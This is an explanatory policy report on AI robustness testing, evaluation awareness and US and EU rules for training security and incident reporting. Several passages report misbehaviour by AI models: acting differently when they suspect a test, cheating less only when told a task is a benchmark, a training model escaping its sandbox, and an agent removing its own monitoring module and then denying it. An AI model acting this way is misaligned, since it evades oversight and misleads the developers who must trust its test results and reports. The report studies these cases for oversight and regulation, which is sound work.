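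A radius of 0.5 is small. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 pixel values, so an attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each by only a third of one level out of 255. By comparison, Rice and colleagues allowed changes of 4 levels in their ImageNet tests. The proof also takes a lot of computing, since the researchers used 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph. It relies on a sample of the noise, so it has a small chance of being wrong, which they set at one in 1,000. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the sample only proves that p is at least 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8 times σ.

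This method does little against jailbreaks, which can change every word of a request. Developers can sometimes prove properties of the software around a language model instead. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which hostile text cannot authorise an action or change which operation the system performs, whatever the model writes. Adaptive attackers, including one with full inside knowledge, failed to break this guarantee. But the proof doesn't cover the content of the model's answers, so an injection could still produce a false summary even if it could never send an email. The model resisted only 94% of the fixed attacks in the same study.

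### Models that suspect a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Models increasingly recognise tests, and some change their behaviour when they do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt included a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

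Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

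The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the difference. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting prompt injections, presumably because the second group took the warning for an attack and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen then told models what the test was measuring. Results improved when they gave the right purpose and worsened when they gave the wrong one, while saying only that it was a test had no significant effect. The comparison with real use is approximate, since no two situations matched exactly, but this experiment is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose can change its result.

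Developers usually estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, which can miss most of the suspicion. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.6, which could identify tests correctly 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests less often (72%) but mentioned them more often (11% of interactions). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

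A developer who tests checkpoints may see a false trend in robustness. If the model gets better at recognising tests during training, the measured attack success rate may fall or rise even though the model would respond to a real attacker as it did before.

More realistic tests make a robustness result easier to trust. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. Infobae reports that an agent may still notice it is in a simulation if its tools return inconsistent results. Real conversations also contain few serious attacks, so testers have to add their own, which may look artificial. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that realism is only part of the answer and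 that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

### What a credible robustness report states

- which checkpoint the testers attacked, with which settings and which filters
- what the attacker could change, what the attacker knew, and how many attempts were allowed
- how the attacks were adapted to this particular defence, and how much time and computing went into them
- which attacks stayed out of training, and whether they came from a different source
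- the number of separate tasks as well as attempts, with an upper limit on the true rate if no attack succeeded
- how often the judge was wrong on answers that people labelled
- how well the model did on harmless tasks with the same settings
- how often the model seemed to suspect a test, and whether its behaviour then changed
- who carried out the test, and what access they had

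## What standards and laws require

Official rules in the United States and the European Union touch on both safeguards, but most set a goal and let the developer choose how to reach it. The most detailed advice on isolation is voluntary, while binding laws deal more with testing, published documents and incident reports.

### NIST's guide to secure development

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added a supplement on AI models to its general guidance on secure software. The supplement, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), ranks each task by priority and distinguishes recommendations from weaker "considerations". NIST calls it a starting point and "not a checklist", so developers may adapt or omit any of it.

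Booth and colleagues give high priority to separating and protecting each development environment, including the one for training, but they list isolation and segmentation only as things to consider. They firmly recommend least privilege for every training pipeline, continuous monitoring, and storing reward models apart from other models and data. They also recommend extra protection for the weights in proportion to the risk, such as signatures, approval by several people, or air gaps. A developer could follow this advice with either an air-gapped cluster or an ordinary network with good access controls.

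The guide's advice on testing is similarly broad. Developers should check data for poisoning before using it, scan models for backdoors and test every model, for example by red teaming. Adding adversarial examples to the training and testing data has medium priority. Developers should also retest a model whenever they retrain it or add a new source of data. Taken literally, this would require testing after every update in a training run, so each developer has to decide what counts as retraining.

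### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or identifies people by their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour or performance. Their protections must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial inputs. Article 15 doesn't mention isolated training, though isolation would be one way to keep out poisoned data and components.

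The term "robustness" in Article 15 of the Act can mislead because it mainly means resistance to errors and faults. The article treats deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, partly because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent legal site, the delays are 16 and 12 months, and the change did not roll back any rules already in force.

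Many high-risk systems will use another company's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines this situation through work with a bank. The company that builds the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance, but may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. This is a particular problem for poisoning, because the company would be responsible for a training run it never saw.

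### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable and widespread enough to do serious harm across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

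Developers can follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, but following it is not conclusive proof. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Under the Code, developers run light evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, including during development. Developers choose and must justify these points, which can be based on date, amount of computing or stage of training. Before release they carry out a full risk assessment, which covers how well the model's safeguards hold up against jailbreaks and against fine-tuning meant to remove them. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers considered in the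 assessment. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The Code requires the developer to state which attackers its security measures should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. State attackers must be included only if the developer expects them, although Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most likely to tamper with a training run. The Code lists measures such as encrypting the weights, limiting who can use them and guarding against sabotage by insiders, including AI models. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

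The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense for theft, since few people would steal a model worse than one they can get for free, but little sense for tampering, because a backdoor in a less capable model can still harm its users. The developer would still have to meet Article 55's general duty of adequate cybersecurity.

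### US state laws

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Olmo 3's pretraining took about 10²⁴ operations, or 1% of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they assess dangerous capabilities and how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 covers tampering with the weights as well as theft, but it doesn't specify how strong the protection must be. Because a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework,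 it has a reason to promise little in it.

SB 53 also imposes some requirements before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not require them.

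New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

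| | Isolation of training | Adversarial testing | Duties before release | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guide (voluntary) | separate and protect environments; isolation is one option | red teaming is one option; retest after retraining | none that bind | audits, not necessarily by outsiders |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | not mentioned; measures against poisoning where appropriate | measures against adversarial inputs where appropriate | meet Article 15 | for some systems |
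| EU, systemic-risk models, with the Code | adequate cybersecurity, based on the attackers the developer names | documented; at trigger points and before release | full risk assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office | independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| US state laws | California: publish how unreleased weights are protected | California: publish how dangerous capabilities are assessed | published frameworks; in California, also summaries of internal risks | Illinois: annual audits from 2028 |

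### What the rules leave open

Developers largely decide for themselves how strong their isolation should be. Under the Code, the required strength depends on which attackers they name, and under California law it depends on the practices they publish. The SL5 draft is far more specific, down to the radio shielding on server racks, but no law requires developers to follow it.

The choice of attacks is also left open. "Adversarial testing" could mean replaying a list of old jailbreaks or spending weeks on attacks designed for one model. Adaptive attacks have broken defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks. A regulator could argue that "state of the art" in Article 55 now means adaptive attacks, but the article doesn't name any method.

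Article 55, the Code and SB 53 don't specify how many attempts a test should include, or whether to count successes per attempt or per task. The Code comes closest to setting a number because it requires testers to match the attacker, and an attacker who can try 200 times is more capable than one who can try once. The Code also requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If all five were failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Five samples can help the AI Office see how a test worked but can't confirm its result, though the office can ask for more.

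Developers who can choose their own trigger points could leave important checkpoints untested. Suppose the Allen Institute had tested Olmo 3 at the end of pretraining and then each time the total computing doubled. Pretraining took 44.5 days on up to 1,024 GPUs and the later stages took about 12 days, so the run would have ended before the next test. Yet Tulu 3 lost most of its resistance to template attacks in these later stages. The full assessment before release could still catch such a loss, but the developer might then have to repeat several stages to correct it.

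### Would a developer have to report a sandbox failure?

In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got out of its sandbox and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had not released the model, and it did little harm.

NIST's guide recommends raising alerts and looking for root causes, but it doesn't require developers to tell anyone outside their organization. Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't require reporting either.

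Article 55 requires reports only of serious incidents. The Code sets deadlines according to what the model's involvement led to:

| Consequence | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| a death | 10 days |
| serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

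The reporting deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. A few questions to a chatbot would almost certainly not have to be reported, but the break-in at Hugging Face probably would, as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected its alert to that break-in on 20 July, so under the Code it would have had until 25 July to report it.

Under the Code, if a near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer has to reassess its safety framework and may have to update its report on a similar model already on sale. The AI Office could therefore learn of a sandbox failure indirectly, perhaps months later.

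California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm, meaning death, bodily injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. No harm is required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

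OpenAI probably had no duty in California to report the September model's use of a misconfigured service, because that isn't obviously deception. The OpenAI agent that removed its own monitoring module and then denied it comes closer to the definition, but even that would count only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The failure might still appear in the regular summaries of internal risk if the developer counts training as internal use.

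If New York and Illinois interpret "critical safety incident" as California does, an event that doesn't qualify in California wouldn't qualify in those states either. New York's deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but it applies only to events that qualify.

### Precise rules or flexible ones

Two developers can both comply with vague rules while doing very different amounts of work. Punzi and colleagues argue that the AI Act imposes detailed duties but gives limited guidance on carrying them out, and they wrote a checklist of questions to help. They also warn that voluntary rules leave companies so much discretion that practice becomes uneven. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it similarly found that some developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent or insufficient. Precise rules would let a regulator compare developers and show that one had broken the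 law.

Flexible rules can adapt as attacks change. If a law had listed the best-known jailbreaks of 2024, developers could now pass by resisting little else. A published list could also leak into training data and inflate test scores. A law requiring an air gap could impose large costs for an uncertain benefit, because nobody has measured how much safety one adds to a training run. Precise rules also take time to write, as the delays to the EU standards show.

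These arguments apply to different parts of a rule. Attack methods and isolation technology change quickly, so it makes sense to leave them flexible. Disclosure requirements change much more slowly. A law could require developers to report the checkpoint, the number of attempts and whether the attacks were adapted to the model with every robustness result, without prescribing any of these choices.

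A precise rule would also work for sandbox failures. It could require developers to report every case in which a model in training reaches a system outside its permitted boundary, whether or not it does harm. The main drawback is that a developer with good monitoring would report more failures than one with poor monitoring, and might seem less safe as a result. Keeping the reports confidential would reduce that problem, and California already exempts its incident reports from public-records requests.
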